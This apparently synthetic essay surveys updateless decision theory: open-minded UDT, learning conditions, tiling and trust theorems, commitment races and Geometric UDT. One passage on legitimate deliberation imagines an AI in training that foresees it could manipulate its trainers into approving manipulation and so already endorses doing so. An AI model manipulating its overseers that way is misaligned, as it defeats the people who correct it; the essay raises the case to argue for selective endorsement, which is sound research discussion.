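Growing awareness doesn't help with all the cases that trouble Demski. An agent that has paid Omega every week because of one coin toss hasn't thought of anything new, and an agent whose prior includes Lizard World has been aware of the lizards from the start. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, he states two conditions under which an updateless agent would also learn from ordinary evidence. (UDT is updateless decision theory.)

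Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be what it would become if the agent conditionalized on the information it actually receives over time.

- *Learning-UDT*: for each n, there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility according to Pₙ.
- *Eventual Learning*: at each time t, the agent makes the updateless choice with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) increases monotonically without bound.

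Learning-UDT includes the case n = 0, so the agent must eventually do what its original prior recommends. It must also do what P₁, P₂ and all the later credences recommend, which is possible only if all these recommendations come to agree. No agent can satisfy this condition in the repeated mugging on one coin, because P₀ recommends paying every week, while P₁, which takes into account that the coin fell tails, recommends refusing every week.

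Eventual Learning lets the agent abandon its original prior. Suppose it always decides using its credences from ten weeks earlier, and uses P₀ for the first ten weeks. In the repeated mugging, it pays for ten weeks and then stops. It also stops obeying the lizards once it has lived on Earth long enough for the credences it uses to reflect that fact. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, however, the agent keeps paying. In week 50 it uses P₄₀, which reflects much of what it has seen of Omega's honesty but not the result of this week's toss. Demski particularly wants this last result because he thinks an agent should be able to learn that it is in a counterfactual mugging and still pay.

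The condition doesn't require any delay. An agent that conditionalizes immediately satisfies it, and so does one that waits a million years before it learns anything. Demski acknowledges in a footnote to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that he hasn't specified how fast the agent should learn, though he has a slow rate in mind. Any particular delay also creates an odd cutoff. If Omega announced the result of a toss and waited eleven weeks before asking for the $100, the agent with a ten-week delay would refuse, so it would get nothing if the coin fell heads.

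Demski doesn't claim that Eventual Learning is a requirement of rationality. He uses it to show that updateless choice can conflict with learning.

Another way to satisfy Learning-UDT is to keep the original prior but restrict what it can contain, so that no branch influences decisions in another forever. The imaginary critic in Demski's essay objects that this is advice to be delusional unless reality is restricted in the same way. Demski grants that repeated muggings and Lizard World are possible. He compares the restriction to a common assumption in learning theory, that the environment has no deadly traps, which researchers make because an agent that might die from its first experiment can't safely explore. He also suspects that an agent with limited computing power might satisfy the restriction automatically, since it can believe in only so many connections between branches at once.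 It remains an open problem whether an agent can have a prior broad enough to learn from and still satisfy Learning-UDT.

### The price of stopping

An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning loses value by its original prior when it stops paying. If it values a dollar next week at 99 cents, as before, paying forever on one coin is worth $495,000 and stopping after 100 weeks is worth about $314,000. In the first week, the agent would spend up to about $181,000 on a device that forced it to keep paying. It can foresee that it will learn from the coin toss, and by its prior it should prevent this learning.

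A longer delay reduces the agent's incentive to bind itself. If the agent stopped after 500 weeks, the gap would be only about $3,300. But the agent's losses on tails are discounted at the same rate, so paying forever costs it $10,000 in today's money. After 100 weeks it has secured 63% of the possible gain and, if the coin fell tails, paid 63% of the possible cost. After 500 weeks both figures are over 99%. By the time the delay is long enough to remove the incentive, the agent has therefore lost nearly all the money it could have saved by stopping.

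Demski and a commenter on his essay disagreed about whether such a compromise achieves anything. Demski thought the agent could get some of the benefit of being updateless, without sacrificing too much in one branch, by accepting Omega's offer a limited number of times. The commenter answered that in each decision the agent still has to choose between learning and keeping its strategic advantage. Both seem right. The agent can divide its choices between the two aims, but every week involves a loss, judged by its original prior if it refuses to pay and by its later credences if it pays.

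Demski's imaginary critic uses this incentive to argue that any agent that updates will want to rewrite itself as an updateless one. Demski replied that nobody had shown that an updateless agent would keep its own rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later sketched basic results of that kind. Demski also expects an agent with a broad prior to notice that it has trouble learning and to rewrite itself for that reason.

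### Adding hypotheses and still finding the truth

An agent that may revise its prior at any time could in principle keep revising it and never settle on the truth. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) studied this risk for beliefs in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*. They started from a proposal by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, from whom Macé and colleagues took the term "open-minded". In this proposal, an agent uses a short list of hypotheses to predict a sequence of outcomes, such as coin tosses. When someone suggests another hypothesis, she adds it to the list and keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones.

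If an ordinary Bayesian gives the true hypothesis a positive prior probability, her predictions will converge to the true probabilities with probability one. This "probability one" is calculated from the true hypothesis, whereas the martingale result showed only that the agent herself is certain her beliefs will settle. Sterkenburg and de Heide showed that an open-minded agent has the same guarantee once someone suggests the true hypothesis, if there is a limit to how many more hypotheses she will add.

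Without a limit on the credence she gives new hypotheses, the agent can fail to converge. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and she already has that hypothesis on her list. Someone repeatedly suggests a new hypothesis that the next toss is certain to be tails, and she gives it a credence of 20% each time. Even if all her other hypotheses correctly give tails a 10% chance, her credence in tails at those moments will be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%.

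Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that the agent can still fail even if she sets aside a fixed reserve of prior probability for all the hypotheses she will ever add, because people can design new hypotheses to fit the past. Suppose she has seen a fair coin tossed 20 times. A hypothesis that makes those exact results certain fits them 2²⁰ (about a million) times as well as the truth does. If she gives it a prior of one in a million and then takes the 20 tosses into account, it ends up about as probable as the truth, and it can predict anything for the next toss. Her reserve shrinks with each addition, but if new hypotheses arrive at longer and longer intervals, each has more past data to fit, which can make up for its smaller prior.

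Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution keeps the reserve and stops new hypotheses from getting credit for old data. The agent treats each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as she did, so its starting credence is the prior she takes from her reserve. Once the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent's predictions of the next outcome converge to the true probabilities with probability one, however many false hypotheses are added later. They conjecture that the same holds for her predictions about the whole future.

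The result is awkward for the open-minded updateless agent. In ordinary problems, where no branch affects another, its policy is to act as if it had conditionalized its revised prior on all its evidence. That revised prior is supposed to be the one it should have had at the outset, so a hypothesis that someone designed to fit the data gets full credit for fitting them. The agent could adopt the new rule, but it would then be treating the hypothesis as new rather than as one it should have considered from the start. It could also give very detailed hypotheses very low priors. If specifying 20 tosses lowered a hypothesis's prior by a factor of a million, that would cancel the advantage it gains by fitting them. Macé and colleagues mention favoring simple hypotheses as one possible principle for setting priors, but warn that this will often require too much computation.

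Sterkenburg and de Heide also point out that open-minded agents are dynamically incoherent. Such an agent may now expect to believe one thing after seeing certain data, but end up believing another if she has added a hypothesis by then. They mention that the philosopher Colin Howson answered a similar worry about inconsistency over time with "so what?" Sterkenburg and de Heide's guarantee concerns predictions of outcomes that the agent will eventually see, so it doesn't imply that she has given the right weight to branches that didn't happen.

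### Which revisions should count

The agent that raised its credence in No-mega from 10% to 50% had already thought of No-mega, so it hadn't grown in awareness. But one of the three authors later explained in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that they also meant to allow revisions from "philosophy", meaning reflection on how to set priors. Their original post left the details to future work.

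Demski supports such revisions with a thought experiment about AI. Suppose people knew exactly what they valued and only had to choose a prior for an updateless AI that would pursue it. His imaginary critic would give it the human prior. But nobody can write that prior down, so the AI would have to work it out. Suppose it had two candidates left, and one was so bad that even an equal mixture of the two would lead to decisions people would consider catastrophic. The critic agrees that the AI should abandon the bad candidate once it learns which is right. Demski replies that people, too, are still finding out which prior they should use.

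A commenter thought an ordinary updateless agent could handle this. Suppose one of two envelopes holds $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation would reveal which is which. An updateless agent whose prior connects the envelopes to the computation will run it if there is time and otherwise open neither envelope. Demski answered that this works only if each hypothesis concerns its own world, unlike the agent that wanted rainbows even in worlds where it valued puppies.

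The agent still needs a standard for telling a better opinion about heads from the discovery that the coin fell tails. Demski suggests one for coins in a footnote to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. He calls a toss fair if he can naturally see it as part of a sequence in which about half the tosses are heads and there is no other pattern he could exploit. Seeing tails doesn't change this, so heads keeps its weight of 0.5, but learning that the coin is biased does. The standard is less helpful with the digits of π, because whether they have an exploitable pattern depends on how much the agent can compute. A claim about a digit that deserved a weight of 0.5 when the agent was slow may not deserve it once the agent has a faster computer.

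Mathematical claims also make it hard to say what prior the agent should have had. Suppose Omega mentions a digit of π that the agent had never thought about and immediately proves what it is. The agent is supposed to use the credence it should have had at the outset if it had been aware of the question, but there is no agreed way to set such credences. Macé, Clifton and Kollin replied on LessWrong that every theory that needs priors over mathematical claims has this difficulty. That is fair, but their agent needs such priors more often than most, because it has to reconstruct one each time it thinks of something new.

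Another commenter on Demski's essay objected more broadly that an agent can't tell in advance which updates are safe, because somebody might punish it even for updating on which beliefs it endorses. Demski said he was comfortable assuming, in order to get clean results, that this doesn't happen, as long as the theory behaved fairly sensibly if it did happen. On that view, a theory of legitimate revisions works only in environments that don't penalize them, and the agent would need to judge from experience whether it is in one.

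### Exploitation and early commitments

A normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If her revised prior for crazy predictors is 50%, she will swerve once she has thought of them. A normal predictor that foresees this will go straight, which makes her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She gets −1 against an opponent that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

Macé and colleagues consider a version of the theory that prevents this by having the agent revise its policy unless doing so would let someone exploit it. In chicken, this agent goes straight even after thinking of crazy predictors, although going straight is worth −5 by its own revised prior. They show that, in general, an agent can't both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy, because if Alice had known about crazy predictors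 from the start, she would have chosen to swerve and accepted that normal predictors would take advantage of her swerving.

In a *commitment race*, agents hurry to commit before their rivals do, as the drivers did in Soto's version of chicken. The person who first described these races on LessWrong objected that open-minded agents would still race, because each could commit to some outrageous strategy so that others would become aware of it, revise their priors and give in. He asked why this was any better than ordinary exploitation, in which someone makes threats because he knows that his victim gives in to them. The authors replied that open-mindedness only encourages rivals to make an agent aware of things it would have wanted to know anyway.

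The paper's reply works if the agent weighs a new possibility independently of the rival who pointed it out. If Alice thinks she should have given crazy predictors a 5% chance, a normal predictor gains nothing by imitating one, because she will go straight and they will crash. But the probability she uses should reflect how many drivers have committed to going straight, for whatever reason. If open-minded drivers tend to swerve, more drivers will commit, and that probability will rise. Once it passes 10%, swerving is her best policy, and the drivers who committed early have won the commitment race.

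A different commenter objected that any mechanism for revoking a commitment makes it less valuable. The reply was that Alice loses nothing in expectation under the prior she thinks she should have had. Each claim is right relative to a different prior. Under Alice's original prior, which included only normal predictors, being known as open-minded can lower her result from 0 to −1. Under a revised prior of 50%, swerving raises her expected result from −5 to −1. Alice has only the original prior when she decides whether to bind herself.

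Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded only if staying open-minded takes more computation, if it might lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or if others treat open-minded agents differently. The last condition is likely to hold in a commitment race, since a rival may find a fixed policy easier to simulate and so take it more seriously. An agent in such a race therefore has a motive to become closed-minded early, when it has thought of the fewest possibilities.

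An updateless agent could protect itself somewhat by reserving some probability for possibilities it hasn't thought of. Suppose Alice gives a 15% chance to "something I've missed" and expects that going straight would then end in a crash. Committing to go straight is worth −1.5 to her, less than the −1 she gets by swerving, so she doesn't commit. The authors agree that such a reserve could prevent some bad commitments. But she has to choose its size without knowing which possibilities it must cover, and if she had reserved 5% instead, she would have committed.

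## Consistency through trust and bargaining instead of one prior

An updateless agent depends on probabilities it has to choose early, including any probability it sets aside for possibilities it hasn't thought of. Trust and bargaining may let it stay consistent while relying less on those choices. An agent that trusts its later self to choose well has no reason to constrain that self's decisions. And if it is unsure which of several hypotheses should guide it, it could look for a policy that is acceptable under each of them, instead of the one that does best on average.

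### When an agent leaves its own rule alone

An agent *tiles* if it would keep its own way of deciding, as the same tile repeats across a floor. Demski and colleagues define tiling in terms of trust between an agent's earlier and later selves. One self trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it would not prefer to. This trust is always relative to a list of possible modifications.

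In *Seeking Collaborators*, a late-2024 call for research partners, Demski describes tiling as a rather severe requirement that rules out many decision theories. He was already working on a tiling theorem for updateless decision theory when he remarked that year that it had none. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he drafted *Understanding Trust* in 2024, and it came out in March 2025. Earlier researchers had studied agents that act only on what they can prove, and had run into Löb's theorem, which limits how far a formal system can trust its own proofs. Stuart Armstrong had noticed that this obstacle doesn't arise for agents that reason with probabilities.

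In the paper's model, an agent's policy gives a response to each possible observation, and some responses are self-modifying acts that force the agent's responses to other observations. Each self-modifying act has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire itself with a soldering iron instead of actually doing it. If we replace every self-modifying act in a policy with its counterpart and fill in the responses the original acts would have forced, we get the *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behavior without any self-modification.

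The first theorem is about the version of updateless choice that picks a whole policy at once. It assumes that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility under the agent's prior. Suppose the agent could either rewire itself at breakfast so that it will pay Omega at lunch, or only pretend to rewire itself and pay anyway. Under the assumption, both options have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewire itself, though it may be indifferent. The assumption fails if someone treats the agent differently because of how it decides, as in the example of the being that killed the families of everyone except Alphabetic Decision Theorists.

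Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every response in advance, so the earlier self has no later decision to trust. A realistic agent has to think again when a situation arises. They want a theorem that satisfies the Vingean principle, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's name for the idea that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular choices.

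### Trusting a choice it can't predict

Dai's original version of updateless choice looks more promising, because it picks one response at a time and can be uncertain about the others. But an agent that chooses this way can fail to coordinate with itself, which can give it a good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press before the second. It always knows which try it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If on the first try it is 90% sure that it will press red on the second, then pressing red is worth $4.50 and pressing green is worth $1. It would want to modify itself so that its second response had to be green, because it could then press green now and collect $10.

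The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. The assumption fails here because always pressing green is the better policy, but pressing green on the first try looks worse than pressing red. If the assumption holds and payoffs depend only on outward behavior, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. The paper calls the assumption bold and unjustifiable. It is close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which is what needed to be explained.

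The third theorem has the agent reason about its later decision, using five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modifying act changes exactly one response, to some other observation, and can't force another self-modifying act.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: a self-modifying act is worth the same as its harmless twin would be if the agent already had the response it wanted to force.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: take the best pair of responses to two observations. The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the second response to be whichever one belongs to the best pair, even if it can't tell which one that is.
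- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the second response that looks best on its own is also the one in the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will do whatever its rule recommends, though it need not know what that will be.

Suppose that in the morning the agent considers forcing its response to something it may see in the evening. By Fine-Grained Fairness, forcing the response is worth the same as only pretending to force it, given that the agent would respond that way anyway. Neither can be worth more than the best pair of morning and evening responses. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well by making the best morning choice and leaving its evening self to find the evening response in that pair. By the last two assumptions, its evening self will do that without being forced, so the agent has nothing to gain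 by forcing its response in advance.

A fourth theorem, in an appendix, reaches the same conclusion from a simpler version of the faith assumption and a stricter version of Action Coordination, which requires that learning one response never changes which other response is best. An agent that expects to press green on both tries satisfies Action Coordination but not the stricter version, because if it learned that one press would be red, it should make the other red too.

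The third theorem relies heavily on Faith in Joint Argmax. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Demski had earlier pointed out that an agent that can't yet work out its future choice might prefer to commit to a fairly good act. The theorem assumes this never happens.

All four theorems also use a single prior for every expected value, but don't specify which prior. The morning self can trust the evening self because both score the options in exactly the same way. The agent that gives No-mega a 10% chance values paying Omega at $4,455 and refusing at $1,000. If it foresees that its evening self will give No-mega a 50% chance and refuse, and it doesn't trust the thinking behind that change, it would spend up to $3,455 in the morning to force itself to pay. If it does trust that thinking, it has no such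 incentive, but the reason for its trust has to come from outside the theorems.

### Attempts to weaken the assumptions

Demski published a follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, in 2025. The earlier paper treated self-modifying acts as a separate class that always work as intended, but in the follow-up, any act has some chance of disrupting the agent's later computation. His *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* trace the project to Garrabrant's idea of improving the theorems by letting instances of the agent communicate.

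*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned and undated manuscript, works on the faith assumption instead. It notes that if the agent's faith in its later choice falls short by ε and the other steps hold exactly, the agent can prefer a self-modifying act by at most ε. This follows directly from the third theorem's reasoning, which uses the assumption only once. The manuscript also argues that the shortfall averages out to zero as the agent learns, if the agent's possible branches are independent in a certain sense or it commits to exploring all its options. This second argument is much longer, and no known author vouches for it.

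None of this removes the shared prior. Demski's current project, according to the MATS mentor profile *Abram Demski*, is about trust between agents that do update. Demski models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when one should trust the other. A good answer would be closer to what a radical probabilist needs, because two inductors can start with very different credences.

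### When a bad prior does little harm

Demski and colleagues admit that a logical inductor is a poor source of priors. Its first credences can be almost anything, so the commitments it would have made at the start are close to arbitrary. They hope that an agent with such a prior could still behave in most situations as if it had updated, and illustrate this with a variant of the mugging.

Suppose Omega tosses a coin, asks for $10 on tails, and pays $100 on heads if it predicts the agent would have paid on tails. The coin's bias is unknown, and the agent's prior is uniform over the possible biases. Before the toss that counts, Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias. Paying is then the better policy only if the chance of tails is below 10/11. After ten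 demonstration tosses that all land tails, that chance is 11/12, so the agent should refuse to pay.

If Omega instead averages over every run of demonstration tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay no matter which run it saw. Refusing after any one run would make Omega less likely to pay after every other run. An updateless agent therefore uses the evidence when, and only when, Omega's prediction takes it into account.

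The same behavior is harder to get when the agent learns by calculating. The paper suggests that a policy should then respond to the agent's full set of beliefs, which brings back the problem of fitting tomorrow's larger set of beliefs inside today's. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical inductor whose changes of credence again count as conditionalization, which gives the policy something to respond to. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport conjecture, without proof, that a few more constraints would make tiling possible for an agent like this.

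### Trust that depends on how beliefs arise

In *Legitimate Deliberation* (November 2025), Demski discusses trust in beliefs the agent doesn't already share. Alice *endorses* Bob's opinion if she expects she would adopt his credence on learning it. The reflection condition amounts to endorsing one's own future opinions. Demski notes that for a radical probabilist, endorsement is only an expectation. If Alice hasn't imagined the situation vividly enough, her reaction to Bob's opinion may surprise her, and that need not be irrational.

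An agent that endorsed all its future opinions could easily be led to adopt bad ones. Demski imagines an AI system that endorses its future opinions this way while people are still training it. If it predicts that its trainers will tell it tomorrow that it should have shut down today, it shuts down today, which is what they would want. But if it predicts that it could manipulate them into approving of manipulation, it already approves of manipulating them. Demski concludes that such a system should endorse its later beliefs selectively, depending on how legitimately it would acquire them.

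He uses *legitimacy* for the standard that reasoning ought to meet before anyone endorses it, and he doubts that a simple theory could capture it. He provisionally lists among its features logical validity, resistance to Dutch books, freedom from motivated reasoning and the use of credible priors. A prior can be credible, for example, because it resembles the priors people justifiably hold or because it has empirical support. A commenter objected that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, and that reasoning from different ones could lead to different conclusions.

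An agent that trusts its later beliefs in this way still needs some initial standards of good reasoning. Unlike an updateless agent with its prior, it can revise these standards by reasoning that meets them, and it doesn't use them to rank every policy in advance. Jeffrey could have accepted such a starting point. But it doesn't give the agent a reason to pay Omega, since legitimate reasoning will leave the agent certain that the coin landed tails.

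### What a decision problem supplies

Demski has also tried to work out what it means to put an agent into a decision problem, in a way that favors updateless choice but leaves room for alternatives. He treats a decision problem as a process that takes a way of deciding and produces a world. The process consults the agent one or more times, and some of these consultations may be only imagined by a predictor. He requires the agent's credences to be *calibrated*, because it would be unfair to blame the agent for a bad result if the problem gave it the wrong credences. He considers two ways to define calibration.

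A problem is *observation-calibrated* if the agent's credences at each consultation equal the true probabilities given what it observes there. It is *subjective-state-calibrated* if, across all the occasions when the agent is consulted with a given set of credences, events happen as often as those credences indicate. The two definitions can give different results for the mugging. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega makes its prediction by imagining the agent hearing that it landed tails. The probability of tails given the observation "the coin landed tails" is 1, so the problem is observation-calibrated if the agent is certain of tails. But half the occasions on which the agent hears this are imagined by Omega after the coin has landed heads, so the problem is subjective-state-calibrated only if the agent's credence in tails is 0.5.

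An agent with that credence thinks its answer is equally likely to cost $100 or to bring in $10,000, so it can agree to pay based on its present credences, without going back to a prior. But the 0.5 depends on how we count. If Omega imagined the scene nine times after heads, tails would get a credence of 0.1 if we counted every occasion equally, but 0.5 if we gave each outcome of the toss the same total weight. Demski dislikes having to settle such questions in the definition of a decision problem.

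He prefers observation calibration because it seems more general. It lets a predictor imagine an agent observing something that never happens. He can use superconditioning to reinterpret nearly every subjective-state-calibrated problem as an observation-calibrated one, and the reverse looks harder. He says he could still come to think the two are equally general.

Updateless choice is optimal if we judge an agent by its average result in an observation-calibrated problem. But Demski acknowledges that an updateless agent also has to supply its own prior, because the problem gives only its credences at the moment of choice. In the mugging, the best policy is to pay if the coin was fair and to refuse if it had only a 0.5% chance of heads. An agent whose credences record only that the coin fell tails is in the same state either way, so no rule that uses only those credences can be optimal in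 both cases. Causal and evidential decision theory do worse when the coin is fair, but they don't need the prior.

One remedy Demski mentions is to include the prior in the agent's beliefs at each moment, alongside its current credences, so that the agent could revise it, as an open-minded agent does. His optimality result also assumes calibration, meaning that the agent's credences match the true probabilities of the problem, so it offers little reassurance to someone who doubts that an early prior is accurate. Demski acknowledges that real agents can be deeply mistaken, but he would give up calibration only in exchange for a guarantee about how the agent learns.

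### Decisions that shouldn't work against each other

Demski's other argument starts from what makes something an agent. An animal's parts serve a common purpose; a shark's skin helps it glide through water, for example, and its heart pumps its blood. He thinks an agent's decisions should also serve a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't set one decision against another. As a rough test, he suggests checking whether some other way of deciding would be better by the standards of every decision the agent makes. If so, the agent's decisions conflict.

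The agent that presses red twice fails this test because at both tries it would prefer to have pressed green twice. An agent that refuses to pay Omega can pass. When it hears that the coin landed tails, it judges by its current credences that paying would cost it $100 and gain nothing, so it wouldn't consider a policy of paying an improvement. The principle therefore rules out some forms of inconsistency without requiring updateless choice.

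Demski suggests that an agent might use the same list of things it could turn out to care about for all its decisions, even when its credences differ between them. The agent would then need a way to choose a policy that takes everything on the list into account.

### Geometric averages

One such method comes from Garrabrant's *geometric rationality*, which replaces some ordinary averages with geometric ones. If an agent gives hypothesis h a probability P(h), and a policy would yield utility U(h) if h were true, the *geometric expectation* of the policy is

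G = Π U(h)^P(h), multiplied over all hypotheses h.

With two equally likely hypotheses, this is the square root of the product of the two utilities. Suppose policy A yields 100 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other, while policy B yields 40 under both.

| Policy | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 50.5 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
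| A with probability 18%, otherwise B | 50.8 | 33.0 | 41.9 | 40.9 |

A has the higher arithmetic mean, but B has the higher geometric mean because a result close to zero under either hypothesis sharply lowers the geometric mean. The last row shows that an agent that can randomize and takes ordinary averages within each hypothesis does slightly better by choosing with a weighted coin. An expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a lottery to both of its prizes, so an agent that ranks policies by geometric means does not maximize expected utility.

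The geometric mean also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. If we add 1,000 to every utility in the table, A's geometric mean is about 1,049 and B's is 1,040, so A ranks higher. Adding a constant would not change an expected-utility ranking. A commenter on *Should We Maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility* objected that the geometric expectation needs non-negative utilities. He thought it suited utility as wealth, which has a natural zero, but not utility as welfare or strength of desire.

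Bargaining theory sets the zero of each party's utility at what that party would get without a deal. John Nash proposed that two parties should choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over this point. As *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* notes, this product is very similar to a geometric mean. The two rank agreements in the same way when the parties have equal weight and we measure utility from the no-deal point. Another advantage of the product is that nobody has to compare the two parties' utilities on a common scale, because doubling one party's utilities doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged.

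### Geometric UDT

Demski applies Nash's rule to a single agent in *Geometric UDT* (2025). He divides the agent's prior into hypotheses and treats each as a party to a negotiation. (No actual negotiation takes place. The agent does the calculation itself.) The no-deal point is the *updateful* policy π₀, under which the agent acts on its latest credences. The agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

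Π [V(π given h) − V(π₀ given h)], multiplied over all hypotheses h,

where V(π given h) is the expected utility of π if h is true. Demski also offers a version that gives more weight to more probable hypotheses. A commenter pointed out that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the formula could select a policy that is worse under both hypotheses. The agent must therefore consider only policies that do at least as well as π₀ under every hypothesis.

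Suppose the agent that doesn't know whether it values puppies or rainbows faces different payoffs. The things it values are worth 50 to it if made in its own world and 80 if it would have made them in the other possible world, perhaps because that world has better materials for them. The agent gets 50 under each hypothesis if it always makes whatever it learns it values, and 80 under each if it always makes the other thing. The second policy's gains over 50 have a product of 30 × 30 = 900, and no other policy has a higher product, so the agent makes rainbows if it learns that it values puppies, and puppies if it learns that it values rainbows. An agent that acted on its latest beliefs would make what it values and get only 50.

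Demski designed the rule for the earlier version of this example, in which rainbows are worth 100 and puppies 90 wherever they are made, and an ordinary updateless agent always makes rainbows.

| Policy | Value if it values rainbows | Value if it values puppies | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make whichever it learns that it values | 100 | 90 | 95 |

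The updateful policy here is in the last row. Any change that produces more rainbows produces fewer puppies, so no policy improves on it under both hypotheses, and the agent keeps it. The agent gives up 5 points of expected utility, by its own prior, to avoid ending up with nothing it values.

A commenter objected that if the agent cares equally about both worlds whichever hypothesis is true, it should make rainbows because they are easier to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if the 50-50 split represented the agent's actual preferences. But if the split represents uncertainty about what the agent values, he said, it can know that Geometric UDT is better by its true values, whatever they are. That is true only compared with the updateful policy. If the agent turns out to value rainbows, always making rainbows would have given it 200, while Geometric UDT gives it 100. Geometric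 UDT protects the agent from the worst result in the table, but someone who wants the highest average has no reason to accept a lower one for that protection.

The rule also fails when two hypotheses have exactly opposed utilities. Anything that helps under one hurts under the other, so every permissible policy gives both a gain of zero. This makes the whole product zero, even if some policy would help a great deal under a third hypothesis. Demski confirmed to a commenter that a single such pair is enough to cause this problem. If every hypothesis on a very broad list has an exact opposite, no improvement on the updateful policy is possible. He suggests that the agent might seek agreement only among a large enough coalition of hypotheses.

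### Where the prior goes

Demski says his rule is still updateless. A policy that can't be improved under one hypothesis without a loss under another also maximizes expected utility for some set of weights on the hypotheses. He calls these weights the *fair prior*, as opposed to the *honest prior*, which records what the agent believes. In the example with rainbows worth 100 and puppies worth 90, the fair prior gives rainbows a weight of 9/19, or about 47%. With that weight, all the policies in the table are tied, so the fair prior permits the bargain but doesn't select it. If puppies were worth 50, the weight for rainbows would fall to 1/3, although the agent would be no less confident that it valued rainbows. The fair prior depends on the agent's options, so the agent can't choose this prior before it knows them.

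The agent still needs its honest prior to calculate the updateful policy that serves as the no-deal point, and to average over whatever remains uncertain within each hypothesis. It must also decide how to divide its possibilities into hypotheses, and in the counterfactual mugging this choice determines whether it pays.

If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the no-deal policy is to refuse. Paying would gain $10,000 under heads and lose $100 under tails, and paying with a smaller probability would scale down both figures together. Every such policy loses money under tails, so the agent refuses. If heads and tails belong to one hypothesis, the agent averages over them, gets an expected gain of $4,950, and pays. With only one hypothesis, the rule is ordinary updateless choice. Demski accepts that an agent might reasonably treat the coin as part of its uncertainty about what it cares about,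 and refuse to pay because it wants its utility in the real world. He says he hasn't fully worked this picture out.

An agent that evaluates heads and tails separately can still make a deal that benefits it either way. Suppose a second predictor offers the mirror image of Omega's game on the same toss, asking for $100 on heads and paying $10,000 on tails. An agent that agrees to pay in both games gains $9,900 however the coin lands, so the rule requires it to pay. But once it sees tails, paying Omega costs it $100 and gains it nothing more. It gets the $9,900 only if it keeps the bargain after seeing the coin, just as an updateless agent keeps to its policy.

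Bargaining gives only partial protection against Lizard World. If the lizards reward visitors who would throw away $100 on Earth, an ordinary updateless agent may throw it away. Under Demski's rule, that would be a loss under the Earth hypothesis, so the agent keeps its money unless something makes up for the loss under that hypothesis. But if the lizards pay $20,000 to visitors who would refuse Omega, as in the original story, paying Omega is a loss under the Lizard World hypothesis. The agent therefore refuses, even if it thinks Lizard World has only a one-in-a-billion chance of existing. An ordinary updateless agent would ignore such a remote possibility. The agent could leave Lizard World off its list of hypotheses, or merge it with Earth, but it would again need to judge in advance which possibilities should count as separate hypotheses.

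Hypotheses that the agent hasn't thought of don't affect the bargain. Suppose the agent first thinks of No-mega after it has agreed to pay both predictors. It can add No-mega to its list and choose a policy again, but it then has to decide whether the old bargain still binds it, and Nash's rule doesn't cover that.
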